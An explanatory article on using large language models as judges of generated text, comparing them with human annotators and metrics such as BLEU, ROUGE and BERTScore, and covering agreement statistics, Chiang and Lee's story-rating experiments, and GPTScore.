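# Using large language models as raters in place of human annotators

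## How people and formulas rate text

Anyone who builds a program that writes text, such as a translator, a summariser or a chatbot, needs a way to find out how good the text is. For decades, researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, have mostly either asked people to read and rate the output or used a formula that scores it by comparing it with text a person wrote. Since about 2023, many have also given a large language model the instructions a human rater would have received and recorded its answer as the rating. Most of the reasons for adopting this method are complaints about human raters or formulas.

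A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with typically billions of adjustable values. Developers train it on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). To produce text, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. The prompt is the text it starts from, which can be a question, a document, instructions or all of these together. Developers train models such as ChatGPT further to follow the instructions in a prompt. Chiang and Lee (2023) point out in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* that such a model can often do a task it never trained on, given only a description of it in the prompt.

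### Human annotation

An annotator is a person who rates or labels texts according to written guidelines. The annotator reads an item, which is a text or pair of texts, and answers a question about one criterion, such as coherence or relevance. Several annotators usually rate each item, and the researcher averages their answers.

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, surveyed 45 papers on computer-written stories, puns, metaphors and similar text. All 45 used raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. The most common choices were a five-point scale (24 papers), three raters per item (16) and 100 items (14). Raters most often judged fluency or grammar, followed by overall quality and then relevance.

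Rating guidelines can be very short. In their form for rating stories, Chiang and Lee told annotators to read a story fragment fully and rate it, and warned them that careless work would not count. They then asked how grammatically correct the text was, how well its sentences fit together, how enjoyable it was, and how relevant it was to the one-line idea the writer had to work from. Annotators answered each question with a number from 1 (lowest) to 5.

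Annotators can interpret questions like these differently. One of Chiang and Lee's raters, who were all certified English teachers, did not count punctuation as grammar. In Karpinska and colleagues' own experiments, one teacher marked slang down as incorrect, while another accepted it because it suited the story. The usual remedy is a rubric, a written description of what earns each score, and Karpinska's teachers said they would have liked one. But of the 24 surveyed papers that used a five-point scale, 19 labelled only the two ends.

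Karpinska and colleagues also ran the standard design. They took 200 writing prompts from an online forum, each with a story by a forum user, and had GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is weak by current standards, write stories for the same prompts. On each of three days, a new group of crowd workers rated the human-written stories under identical settings, with three workers per story. All the workers had good records on the site and were in English-speaking countries. Their mean rating for relevance to the prompt was 3.71 on each of the first two days and 3.46 on the third. A separate group gave the GPT-2 stories 3.44. A researcher who collected ratings of the human stories only on the third day would have concluded that GPT-2 kept to the prompt about as well as people did. Three English teachers using the same interface gave the human stories 3.82 and the GPT-2 stories 2.54.

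Part of the trouble was that workers rushed. Mechanical Turk recorded one worker as spending six minutes per story, but the gaps between that worker's submissions averaged 22 seconds. When the researchers dropped everyone whose median time was under 40 seconds, they lost about 42% of their ratings on average. Calibration also mattered. Workers who saw a human story and a GPT-2 story side by side did score them differently (3.49 against 2.70 for relevance), and the teachers reported needing 10 to 20 stories to settle into the scale, while most crowd workers rate only one or two.

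Rating text gets harder as the text improves. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) reports that untrained evaluators did no better than random guessing at telling the output of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, from human writing. Three kinds of quick training raised their accuracy to 55% at best.

Experts are better raters than crowd workers and cost less than twice as much. To have 200 stories rated, Karpinska and colleagues paid crowd workers $144, teachers they knew $187.50, and teachers from a freelance site $262.50. But experts take time to find, and their ratings can also be inconsistent. When two of the teachers rated again the 60 stories on which they had disagreed most, one of them contradicted their own earlier rating in about a fifth of cases. Chiang and Lee paid each teacher $140 per 200 stories and waited more than a week for the results, which is tolerable for one experiment but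 not for a developer who wants to compare a new version of a system every day.

Human evaluations can also be hard to reproduce. Developers usually care most about how systems rank, and Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* that a ranking which changes from one round of rating to the next gives no sound basis for deciding what to launch. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, tried to repeat published human evaluations but mostly could not begin. Of 116 suitable papers, fewer than 5% contained enough public information for a repeat, and 59 left the number of participants unclear. The team contacted the researchers behind all 116, heard back from 39%, and got sufficient detail for 20. They eventually chose six experiments and found flaws in five. In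 *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, three members of the team, Thomson, Reiter and Belz, later described flaws they kept finding, such as researchers loading the wrong system's outputs or excluding participants ad hoc.

Some experiments were eventually repeated, and the results were better than the search for candidates would suggest. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight reruns of six experiments. In one experiment, people chose which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning to the original, and two laboratories each reproduced the published ranking of all four systems. In another, people rated on a slider how well a rewritten sentence kept its meaning, and the system that came first in the original study came last in the rerun. Experiments with more evaluators tended to repeat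 better, but many studies have few. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites an earlier survey in which 39% of papers used between one and five.

### Formulas

Researchers first turned to formulas because human evaluation was slow and expensive. In *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) noted that people could take months to evaluate machine translation, and that their labour could not be reused. They proposed comparing the machine's translation with a professional's, called the reference, and counting how much the two had in common.

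BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each length from one to four it takes the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) writes the whole score as

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $p_n$ is the share of matching n-grams of length *n* and $BP$ is a penalty for brevity. Two details stop easy cheating. A word earns credit only as many times as it occurs in the reference, so a candidate that repeats "the" six times cannot match six times. And the brevity penalty lowers the score of a candidate that is shorter than the reference, which would otherwise do well by offering a few safe words.

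Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat". One candidate translation ends with the wrong object, and the other is a fair paraphrase.

| Candidate | Single words | Pairs | Triples | Fours | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on the hat | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 0.76 |
| a feline rested upon the rug | 1 of 6 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

Both candidates are as long as the reference, so the brevity penalty does not apply. The mistranslation scores 0.76 out of 1, and the paraphrase scores 0 because its only match is the word "the". A third candidate, the fragment "the cat sat on", matches the reference on every n-gram it contains. The brevity penalty lowers its score from 1 to 0.61, which is still far above the paraphrase's.

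The example makes BLEU look a little worse than it is. Its designers meant it to score a whole test set, where counts from many sentences are combined and a single sentence without matches barely changes the result. They also allowed several references per sentence, and one of those might have included "rug". Still, the weakness is real, and it matters more for freer tasks. A story prompt has far more good responses than a sentence has good translations, so Karpinska and colleagues call overlap scores mostly uninformative for open-ended writing.

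ROUGE (2004) scores summaries much as BLEU scores translations. Its basic version, however, measures the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the candidate, rather than the reverse, because a summary should cover what the reference covers. Another version finds the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, even with gaps. ROUGE does no better than BLEU on the cat sentences. Counting single words, it gives the mistranslation 5 out of 6 and the paraphrase 1 out of 6.

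Later metrics are designed to compare meanings. BERTScore (2020) uses BERT, a language model from Google, to turn each token of a sentence into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that depends on the token and the words around it. Words with related uses get similar lists. BERTScore matches each token in the candidate with the closest token in the reference, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, and averages the results. "Feline" can now count as close to "cat", and "rug" as close to "mat", so the paraphrase scores higher. The mistranslation still scores well, because nearly all its words are identical to the reference and "hat" is fairly close to "mat". In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) describe a more serious version of this fault, in which two sentences that differ only by a "not" can be rated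 as similar although they contradict each other.

BLEURT and COMET, both from 2020, are metrics trained to predict human ratings. BLEURT is a version of BERT trained further on pairs of reference and candidate texts, together with the scores people gave them. COMET works similarly for translation but also uses the sentence in the original language. These learned metrics can detect qualities that nobody wrote into a formula, but which qualities they detect depends on the ratings in their training data. A metric trained on ratings of translation quality estimates translation quality, so a researcher who wants to measure politeness has to collect politeness ratings and train another metric.

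Automatic metrics cost little to run once someone has paid for the references or the training ratings. BLEU takes a fraction of a second to compute, and the embedding metrics take somewhat longer. The same code with the same settings gives the same score for the same texts, but published scores are harder to reproduce because papers leave settings out. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes this problem even with BLEU, and lists missing code and missing information about datasets as common reasons why attempts to reproduce results in the field fail.

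The formulas also depend on the reference, so a poor or unusual one can lower the scores of good candidates. What they measure is fixed, too. Researchers can ask an annotator to ignore style and check factual accuracy, or to judge whether a story is enjoyable, but they can't ask this of BLEU.

These complaints are old. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers on evaluation from 1981 to 2024 and found that authors repeatedly criticised metrics for missing meaning, penalising valid alternatives, or transferring badly between tasks. They also found a long series of papers on the faults of human evaluation.

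### Checking raters against one another

No instrument measures coherence directly, so researchers judge a rater by comparing it with other raters, usually people. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. If two people label 100 comments as "rude" or "not rude" and choose the same label for 80 of them, their agreement is 80%.

That figure flatters them, because two people who paid no attention at all would agree quite often. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* illustrates this with two observers who each toss a fair coin for every case. Both say yes a quarter of the time and both say no a quarter of the time, so they agree on half the cases. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes this share:

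$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If raters agree on 80% of items and chance would produce 50%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, meaning they achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

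Cohen's version calculates $p_e$ from how often each rater uses each label, which can change the result drastically. Suppose both raters call 90% of the comments "not rude". They would then agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them by chance. Observed agreement of 80% now gives a kappa of about −0.11. The raters agree as often as before, but they no longer show any sign of picking out the same comments as rude.

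Plain kappa handles only two raters and counts a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. For rating scales and larger groups, researchers often use the related Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. When Karpinska and colleagues had crowd workers rate the coherence of human-written stories on three days, alpha was 0.14, −0.03 and 0.13. Alpha also reveals a weakness in the teachers' ratings that the averages don't show. All three teachers gave the same grammar score to about a quarter of the GPT-2 stories, yet alpha was 0.00. The mean score was 4.56, and when nearly every story gets a 4 or a 5, raters can match often without sharing a judgement.

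Often the exact scores matter less than the order in which they place the texts. One rater may be strict and another generous while both prefer the same texts. Rank correlation measures how similar the two orders are, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of texts that the two raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's rho replaces each score with its rank and measures how closely the two sets of ranks match.

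A rerun of a rating study can reproduce the order of the systems without reproducing their scores, as happened in one of the reruns that Belz and colleagues collected in 2025. People rated the readability of questions and answers about children's stories from three sources. The original means were 4.95, 4.71 and 4.08, and the rerun's were 4.38, 3.85 and 3.14. Every score fell by more than half a point, but the order held, so rho is 1. In another rerun, people checked scientific definitions from three systems for errors. They found errors in 57%, 51% and 54% of the definitions, compared with 16%, 33% and 67% in the original study. Only one of the three pairs of systems kept its order. That makes tau (1 − 2) / 3, or −0.33, and rho −0.5. These correlations are rough, because with only three systems a single swap changes them a lot.

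A rank correlation can compare systems by their average scores, as here, or compare individual texts. Agreement is harder to reach on individual texts, because averaging removes much of the disagreement. When Chiang and Lee compared their teachers' ratings of individual human-written stories, the average tau between two teachers was 0.38 for relevance, 0.25 for grammar and 0.09 for enjoyment. Although the teachers were trained and had the same instructions, they barely agreed on how to rank the stories by enjoyment.

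Researchers validate a new metric by collecting human ratings for a set of texts, running the metric on the same texts, and reporting the correlation. A high correlation is supposed to show that the metric is valid, meaning that it measures the quality in question. Validity is different from reliability, which means that repeated measurement gives the same result. BLEU is reliable in this sense, since it will give "the cat in the hat" 0.76 every time. But the human ratings have to be reliable too. Belz and colleagues argued in 2023 that without knowing how reproducible human evaluations are, researchers can't know how far to trust them or the automatic scores checked against them.

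## What it means to use a language model as a rater

To use a language model as a rater, researchers give it a prompt containing the guidelines, the text to be rated and the question. Most papers call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. A model in this role is called an LLM evaluator.

### Inputs and outputs

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, describe the evaluator as a function with four inputs and three outputs. If *J* stands for the function, their definition is

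$$(Y, E, F) = J(T, C, X, R)$$

*T* is the type of judgment, which can be scoring a single item, choosing between two, or putting a longer list in order. *C* is the criterion, *X* is the item, and *R* is an optional reference. *Y* is the result, such as a score, a label or a ranking. *E* is an explanation of the result, and *F* is feedback on how to improve the item. A researcher can ask for the result alone or for any combination of the three.

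The made-up prompt below asks for all of them. The model would receive the first five rows as one continuous text and might reply with the last three.

| | Part | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Type of judgment (*T*) | Read the notice and the summary, then give the summary a score from 1 to 5. |
| Prompt | Criterion (*C*) | Judge coverage only and ignore style. 5: nothing a library user needs is missing. 3: one important fact is missing. 1: most of the important facts are missing. |
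| Prompt | Item (*X*) | Notice: Elm Street library will close on Monday 4 May for roof repairs and reopen on Thursday 7 May. Books due during the closure can come back by 9 May without a fine. Summary: Elm Street library is closing for roof repairs on 4 May and will reopen three days later. |
| Prompt | Reference (*R*) | An example of a good summary: Elm Street library is shut from 4 to 6 May, and books due on those days can come back by 9 May. |
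| Prompt | Form of the answer | Explain your score in one sentence, suggest one improvement, and finish with "Score:" and a number. |
| Reply | Explanation (*E*) | The summary gives both dates but leaves out the extra time for returning books. |
| Reply | Feedback (*F*) | Add that books due during the closure can come back by 9 May. |
| Reply | Result (*Y*) | Score: 3 |

The notice is part of the item because a rater can't judge a summary's coverage without the text it summarises. The reference is a second summary for comparison, and the prompt would work without it.

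*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives a more mechanical definition. The researcher combines the item with surrounding text, and the model continues from there. Its output is ordinary text, so someone has to extract the score from it.

A program can misread the score in a model's written answer. Chiang and Lee had their human raters pick one of five options on a form, but let the models answer freely. If a model wrote "On a scale of 1-5, I would give this a 4", a program that took the first number would record a 1. Their program therefore deleted "1-5", "out of 5" and "/5" before taking the first remaining number. Occasionally a model gave a score like 4.5, which they kept because the instructions had not asked for whole numbers.

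### Giving models the annotators' own instructions

When Chiang and Lee submitted their paper in January 2023, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, they knew of no other paper that proposed using language models as an alternative to human raters. Each of their prompts contained the wording of the human rating form, including the warning about careless work, rather than instructions written specially for the models.

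Like Karpinska and colleagues, they used 200 prompts from an online forum, each with one story by a forum user and one by GPT-2, which they had trained further on stories from the forum. They cut all 400 stories to under 150 words. Their three English teachers then rated each story for grammar, cohesiveness (how well the sentences fit together), enjoyment and relevance to the prompt, without knowing whether a person or GPT-2 had written it.

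Four models answered the same questions. T0 is an openly available model trained on many tasks phrased as instructions. Text-curie-001 and the stronger text-davinci-003 are InstructGPT models, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The fourth was ChatGPT. Chiang and Lee collected three answers per question from each of the first three models, as if from three raters, but only one from ChatGPT, because OpenAI limited the number of queries. The table gives the average scores, with the human-written stories first and the GPT-2 stories second.

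| Rater | Grammar | Cohesiveness | Enjoyment | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 3.76 / 3.56 | 4.29 / 3.19 | 3.78 / 2.59 | 3.35 / 2.38 |
| T0 | 2.55 / 2.44 | 2.98 / 3.02 | 3.18 / 3.00 | 2.93 / 2.82 |
| text-curie-001 | 3.19 / 3.23 | 2.82 / 2.82 | 2.85 / 2.86 | 3.06 / 3.01 |
| text-davinci-003 | 4.22 / 4.07 | 4.54 / 4.26 | 3.99 / 3.84 | 4.40 / 4.02 |
| ChatGPT | 3.83 / 2.98 | 3.55 / 2.48 | 2.44 / 1.59 | 3.29 / 2.02 |

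T0 and text-curie-001 did not clearly rate the human stories higher. When asked the same question three times, T0 gave the same answer each time for at most 10% of stories, so its scores were close to random. The scores from text-curie-001 varied much less, but only because it gave almost everything about a 3. Training a model to follow instructions was evidently not enough to make it a usable rater.

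The other two models rated the human stories higher on all four criteria, and the differences were statistically significant, meaning they would rarely arise by chance alone. Karpinska's crowd workers had often not shown this preference when they rated the two sets of stories separately.

But the comparison was easy, because GPT-2 writes much worse than people do, and text-davinci-003's scores still differed far less than the teachers' did. Its cohesiveness scores for human and GPT-2 writing were 0.28 apart, compared with 1.10 for the teachers. This is partly because the model used a narrower part of the scale, but even relative to the spread of each rater's scores, its gap was only about half the teachers' (0.6 standard deviations against 1.2). A preference this weak could easily disappear if the two systems were closer in quality. ChatGPT gave lower scores than the teachers for cohesiveness,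 enjoyment and relevance, but its gap for cohesiveness was 1.07, almost the same as theirs.

Text-davinci-003 also agreed poorly with the teachers about individual stories, which the averages don't show. Chiang and Lee calculated Kendall's tau between the model's average score for each story and the teachers' average. It ranged from 0.12, for the grammar of GPT-2 stories, to 0.43, for their relevance. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.12 means that the two rankings order 56 out of 100 pairs of stories the same way, compared with 50 by chance. A tau of 0.43 means about 72.

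The teachers' own low agreement puts these figures in perspective. For the human-written stories, they compare as follows:

| Kendall's tau | Grammar | Cohesiveness | Enjoyment | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and teachers' average | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Two teachers | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

The model seems to have rated relevance and enjoyment as well as another teacher would. But the comparison favours the model, because averaging three teachers' ratings cancels out some of their individual quirks and makes the average easier to agree with than a single teacher. Chiang and Lee did not report these correlations for ChatGPT.

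Grammar was also a poor test because a second group of teachers found almost no difference in it between the human and GPT-2 stories. The first group had rated all the GPT-2 stories before the human ones, and reviewers of the paper asked whether this mattered. Chiang and Lee hired three more teachers and mixed the stories together. The new teachers still preferred the human stories on the other three criteria, but their grammar scores were 3.89 and 3.88, so a model that found no difference in grammar would have agreed with them.

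Chiang and Lee also showed the first group of teachers ChatGPT's scores and explanations for four stories, saying that they came from another teacher. The teachers agreed outright in 30 of 48 cases. They accepted nearly all the relevance ratings but only half of those for grammar and enjoyment. When asked about enjoyment, ChatGPT sometimes replied that an AI could not experience it, so the researchers asked again until they got a number.

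### Changing the prompt and the settings

A model's answer can depend on details that would hardly affect a person, so Chiang and Lee repeated the story ratings with text-davinci-003 under different conditions. In one version they told the model that it was a human worker hired to rate stories. In another they asked it to explain its decision. They also lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, from 1 to 0, where it always picks the most likely one.

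The model rated the human stories above the GPT-2 stories at every temperature and with every prompt. Lowering the temperature moved the averages by at most 0.17, mostly downwards. Changing the prompt moved them by up to 0.23, a sizeable shift compared with the gaps this model produced between human and GPT-2 stories. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the model gave the GPT-2 stories 3.98 for enjoyment, almost the same as the 3.99 it gave the human stories under the original prompt. A researcher who used a different prompt for each set of stories would have concluded that people and GPT-2 wrote equally enjoyable stories. Chiang and Lee advise comparing only scores that come from the same evaluator and the same instructions.

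### Rating damaged text

In their second experiment, Chiang and Lee used news items that programs had altered through adversarial attacks, which make small changes to a text so that a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) puts it in the wrong category. They took 100 altered items from each of three attacks, all of which replace words with supposed synonyms. The results can be clumsy or misleading, as when "Alltel buys Cingular properties" became "Alltel uses Cingular properties".

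Three teachers and ChatGPT rated the items for fluency. The teachers gave the original items 4.55 on average, and gave the output of the attacks Textfooler, PWWS and BAE 2.17, 2.16 and 3.01 respectively. ChatGPT gave the originals 4.32 and the attacks 2.12, 2.42 and 3.71. Its scores for PWWS and BAE were higher than the teachers', but it also rated all three attacks below the originals and BAE the highest of the three. However, it rated PWWS above Textfooler, while the teachers' averages for the two were almost equal. Chiang and Lee point out that two of the three teachers also rated PWWS higher, though for one of them the difference was only 1.40 to 1.36.

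The raters also judged whether each altered item kept the meaning of the original. To check that the models could make this judgment, the researchers showed them pairs of identical items. ChatGPT gave every pair a 5, but text-davinci-003 averaged only 4.56, so it sometimes rated identical texts as differing in meaning, a mistake an attentive annotator would hardly ever make.

### Costs and advice

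Rating 200 stories with text-davinci-003 cost less than $5 and took a few hours, compared with $140 per teacher and more than a week. Chiang and Lee recommend language models for quick, cheap checks during development. They advise keeping human evaluation for the stage before release, because people will use the system. They also advise against using the models for tasks that depend on factual knowledge, since the models can get facts wrong.

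Researchers have often changed the original annotators' instructions before giving them to a model. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) compares how three studies handled the fluency question from SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings. The original annotators saw five summaries together and judged, from 1 to 5, whether the individual sentences were well written and grammatical. One later study wrote its own definition and used a scale from 1 to 3. Another kept the original definition but described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. The third gave no definition and asked for either a comparison or a score out of 10. In studies like these, a model may disagree with the annotators because it was given a different question.

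### Neighbouring methods

Surveys differ on what else counts as LLM-as-a-judge. Gu and colleagues use the term broadly, for graders, critics, verifiers and reward models. The case for replacing annotators concerns a narrower practice, in which the researcher describes the task in words and the model answers in words. Several related methods lack one or both of these features.

One way to use a language model as a rater is to score a text by its probability, meaning how likely the model would be to produce it. GPTScore, from 2023, does this with a description of the criterion in the prompt. The model doesn't generate an answer to a question about the text or an explanation of the score.

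Trained metrics such as BLEURT and COMET can't follow instructions, so measuring each new quality requires more training. With an LLM evaluator, rewriting the criterion in the prompt may be enough.

Reward models work much like trained metrics. Developers typically train one on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict how much people would like a new answer. They then use its scores to train a chatbot, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A prompted evaluator can serve the same purpose, and Li and colleagues describe systems in which a model's own judgments of its answers guide its training. The term "reward model" can therefore refer to any model used this way, as well as to the specific type trained on people's choices.

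Fine-tuned judges, such as Prometheus and JudgeLM, are language models trained further to evaluate text. According to *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the training examples come from people or from a language model, often a stronger one such as GPT-4. These judges still read instructions and write a reply, so they fit the definition of an LLM evaluator. But someone has to assemble the examples first, and those examples influence what the judge looks for.

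Checks written in code are the least like annotation. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a test for an agent (a program in which a language model carries out tasks) that handles a customer's refund. Code checks that the refund went through, that it did not exceed $100, and that the conversation took at most ten turns. A language model used as a rater checks whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly. Code is faster and cheaper and gives the same result every time, but it can fail a good answer that doesn't match the expected pattern. A model handles variation better, but its results can change from run to run, and Anthropic advises developers to calibrate it against human graders.

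### Marking answers against a key

Some uses are hard to classify. Suppose a quiz asks who wrote *Frankenstein*, the answer key says "Mary Shelley", and a chatbot answers "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley". A program that requires an exact match marks this wrong, but a language model given the question, the key and the answer can mark it right.

This fits the definition because the type of judgment is a yes-or-no label, the criterion is correctness, and the key is the reference. But the key already gives the correct answer, so the evaluator only has to decide whether two short phrases mean the same thing, which is much less than the teachers had to do with a story.

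Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, compared ways of marking the answers that four small language models gave to 300 factual questions. Two annotators who marked the same answers agreed fairly closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 on ordinary questions and 0.75 on ambiguous ones. For one set of answers to ordinary questions, the researchers rated each automated marker good, medium or bad by how well it predicted the human marks. They rated exact matching bad and both LLM evaluators good.

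A version of ROUGE was too, if the researchers accepted every answer that scored at least 0.1, but it dropped to medium with a cutoff of 0.3. A formula can evidently mark answers if someone has human marks to choose the cutoff with. A model's success at marking answers is therefore weak evidence that it can rate coherence or enjoyment, where there is no answer key and annotators agree much less.

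### How common the practice is

Research on text generation now uses LLM evaluators more often than human raters. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 conference papers. Fewer than 1% of papers used an LLM evaluator before 2023, compared with 46% in 2025. From 2020 to 2025, human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% of papers, while about 95% of papers over the whole period used automatic metrics such as BLEU. Machine translation papers used almost no LLM evaluators until 2025.

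Researchers often use an LLM evaluator without checking its accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that 16% of the 2025 papers, or about a third of those that used an LLM evaluator, compared it with human ratings. In the narrower field of measuring how uncertain language models are, Ilia and Aziz found that only 14 of 61 papers with automated marking had validated it against human judgments. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to make this comparison on a representative sample.

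Companies use LLM evaluators too, usually alongside people. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, surveyed organisations for its *State of Agent Engineering*. Of those that ran evaluations, 53.3% used LLM evaluators and 59.8% used human review. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses 21 evaluators to monitor a service that handles millions of messages a month. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that at first only 0.6% of the messages these evaluators flagged were real failures. The team then softened the rubrics, chose a suitable model for each evaluator, and flagged a message only if it failed in every one of several runs. The share of correct flags rose to 49%, and the evaluators still caught every serious failure the team had written to test them.

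## How in-context learning and instruction tuning let a model rate text

A language model rates a text in the same way as it writes one, by predicting tokens. From everything in the prompt it computes a number *z* for each token in its vocabulary, and it turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here *x* is the whole prompt, *v* is a possible next token, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the prompt asks for a score from 1 to 5 and ends with "Score:", a model that follows instructions puts nearly all the probability on the tokens "1" to "5". A program then picks the most likely token or samples one according to the probabilities.

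The guidelines, the scale and any examples are all part of *x*, so changing them shifts probability from one score to another. The table gives invented probabilities for the library notice summary that left out the extra time for returning books.

| Prompt contains | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale only | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Scale and rubric | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
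| Scale, rubric and examples of strict marking | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

When the prompt contains only the scale, the most likely score is 4. Adding the rubric, which reserves a 3 for summaries that miss one important fact, makes 3 the most likely score. Adding the strictly marked examples then moves some probability from 3 to 2. The model's weights stay the same throughout. Researchers call this in-context learning, in which a model does a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, without further training.

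The usual explanation for why the probabilities should resemble people's ratings is that pretraining on large amounts of text teaches a model what people praise and criticise, instruction tuning teaches it to do the task described in the prompt, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brings its preferences closer to people's. Researchers have tested some parts of this explanation much better than others.

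### Pretraining

Pretraining text includes product reviews with star ratings, marked essays, editors' comments and arguments about films. To predict how many stars follow a review, or what a critic writes after quoting a clumsy sentence, a model has to learn which features of a text lead to praise or complaint. This explanation is plausible, but testing it directly would require a second model trained on the same text with all reviews and criticism removed.

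Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tested language model ratings indirectly. They collected 2.8 million texts whose success was on record, such as research papers that conferences accepted and stories that readers upvoted. A model trained directly on the texts and outcomes usually predicted success better than a method that used only a language model's scores for each text on a list of written criteria. If language models rate text best in the fields most common in their training data, this gap should be smaller in those fields.

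To estimate how much text from each field a model would have seen in training, the researchers counted typical phrases from six fields in Dolma, an open collection of pretraining text. They found no relationship between these counts and the size of the gap (Spearman's rho was 0.12 over 11 tasks). Peer review, the second most common field in the collection, had some of the largest gaps. Six fields and a handful of phrases are too few to rule out an effect, but the result doesn't support the idea that models judge text better in fields that are more common in their training data.

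Better evidence that pretrained models have learned something about quality comes from a method that doesn't prompt them for a rating.

### GPTScore

Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, assumed that a good text is one the model would be likely to write if someone asked for a good text. To measure the fluency of a summary, they put the article in a prompt that asks for a fluent and grammatical summary, add the summary that they want to evaluate, and look up how probable the model finds each of its tokens. The score is

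$$\text{GPTScore}(h \mid d, a, S) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} w_t \log p(h_t \mid h_{<t}, T(d, a, S))$$

where $h$ is the text under evaluation, with tokens $h_1$ to $h_m$, and $h_{<t}$ is the part before token *t*. *T* is a template that combines the task description *d*, the definition of the criterion *a*, and any other text *S*, such as the article. The weights $w_t$ could make some tokens count more than others, but Fu and colleagues weighted all tokens equally.

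Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three tokens of a short text. The average of their logarithms is about −1.5. If the last token were a strange choice with a probability of 0.001, the average would fall to about −3.1. A single odd word can therefore lower the score a lot, and so can a rare name that is correct.

The researchers tested 19 models, from a version of FLAN-T5 with 80 million parameters to versions of GPT-3 with 175 billion. They used nine datasets, most with human ratings on several criteria, which makes 37 combinations of dataset and criterion. The researchers describe these as 37 datasets and 22 criteria. The texts were summaries, translations, chatbot conversations, and restaurant descriptions generated from tables of facts.

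For most of this material, they compared a bare prompt with one that named the criterion. For the translations and restaurant descriptions, they also tried adding examples. The table gives the Spearman correlation with human ratings, averaged across the models.

| Texts and criterion | No instruction | Instruction | Instruction and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries: coherence | 0.380 | 0.402 | not tested |
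| News summaries: fluency | 0.358 | 0.372 | not tested |
| News summaries: relevance | 0.313 | 0.322 | not tested |
| Translations: accuracy | 0.274 | 0.278 | 0.297 |
| Translations: fluency | 0.102 | 0.111 | 0.160 |
| Translations: overall quality | 0.310 | 0.321 | 0.333 |
| Cambridge restaurants: informativeness | 0.391 | 0.406 | 0.403 |
| Cambridge restaurants: naturalness | 0.277 | 0.298 | 0.332 |
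| San Francisco restaurants: informativeness | 0.255 | 0.247 | 0.240 |
| San Francisco restaurants: naturalness | 0.291 | 0.317 | 0.342 |

Fu and colleagues emphasise that instructions helped and that examples often helped more. The first column seems at least as important. Most of the correlation was there before anyone told the model what to look for. Even the smallest GPT-2 in the test, from a family of models that had no instruction tuning and that wrote the weak stories in Karpinska's experiments, reached 0.28 for both fluency and relevance on the news summaries with no instruction. The basic version of ROUGE, which had the advantage of a reference summary, reached 0.15 and 0.26. (ROUGE did better on another dataset, where people had counted how much of the reference's content each summary covered. That is close to what ROUGE measures.)

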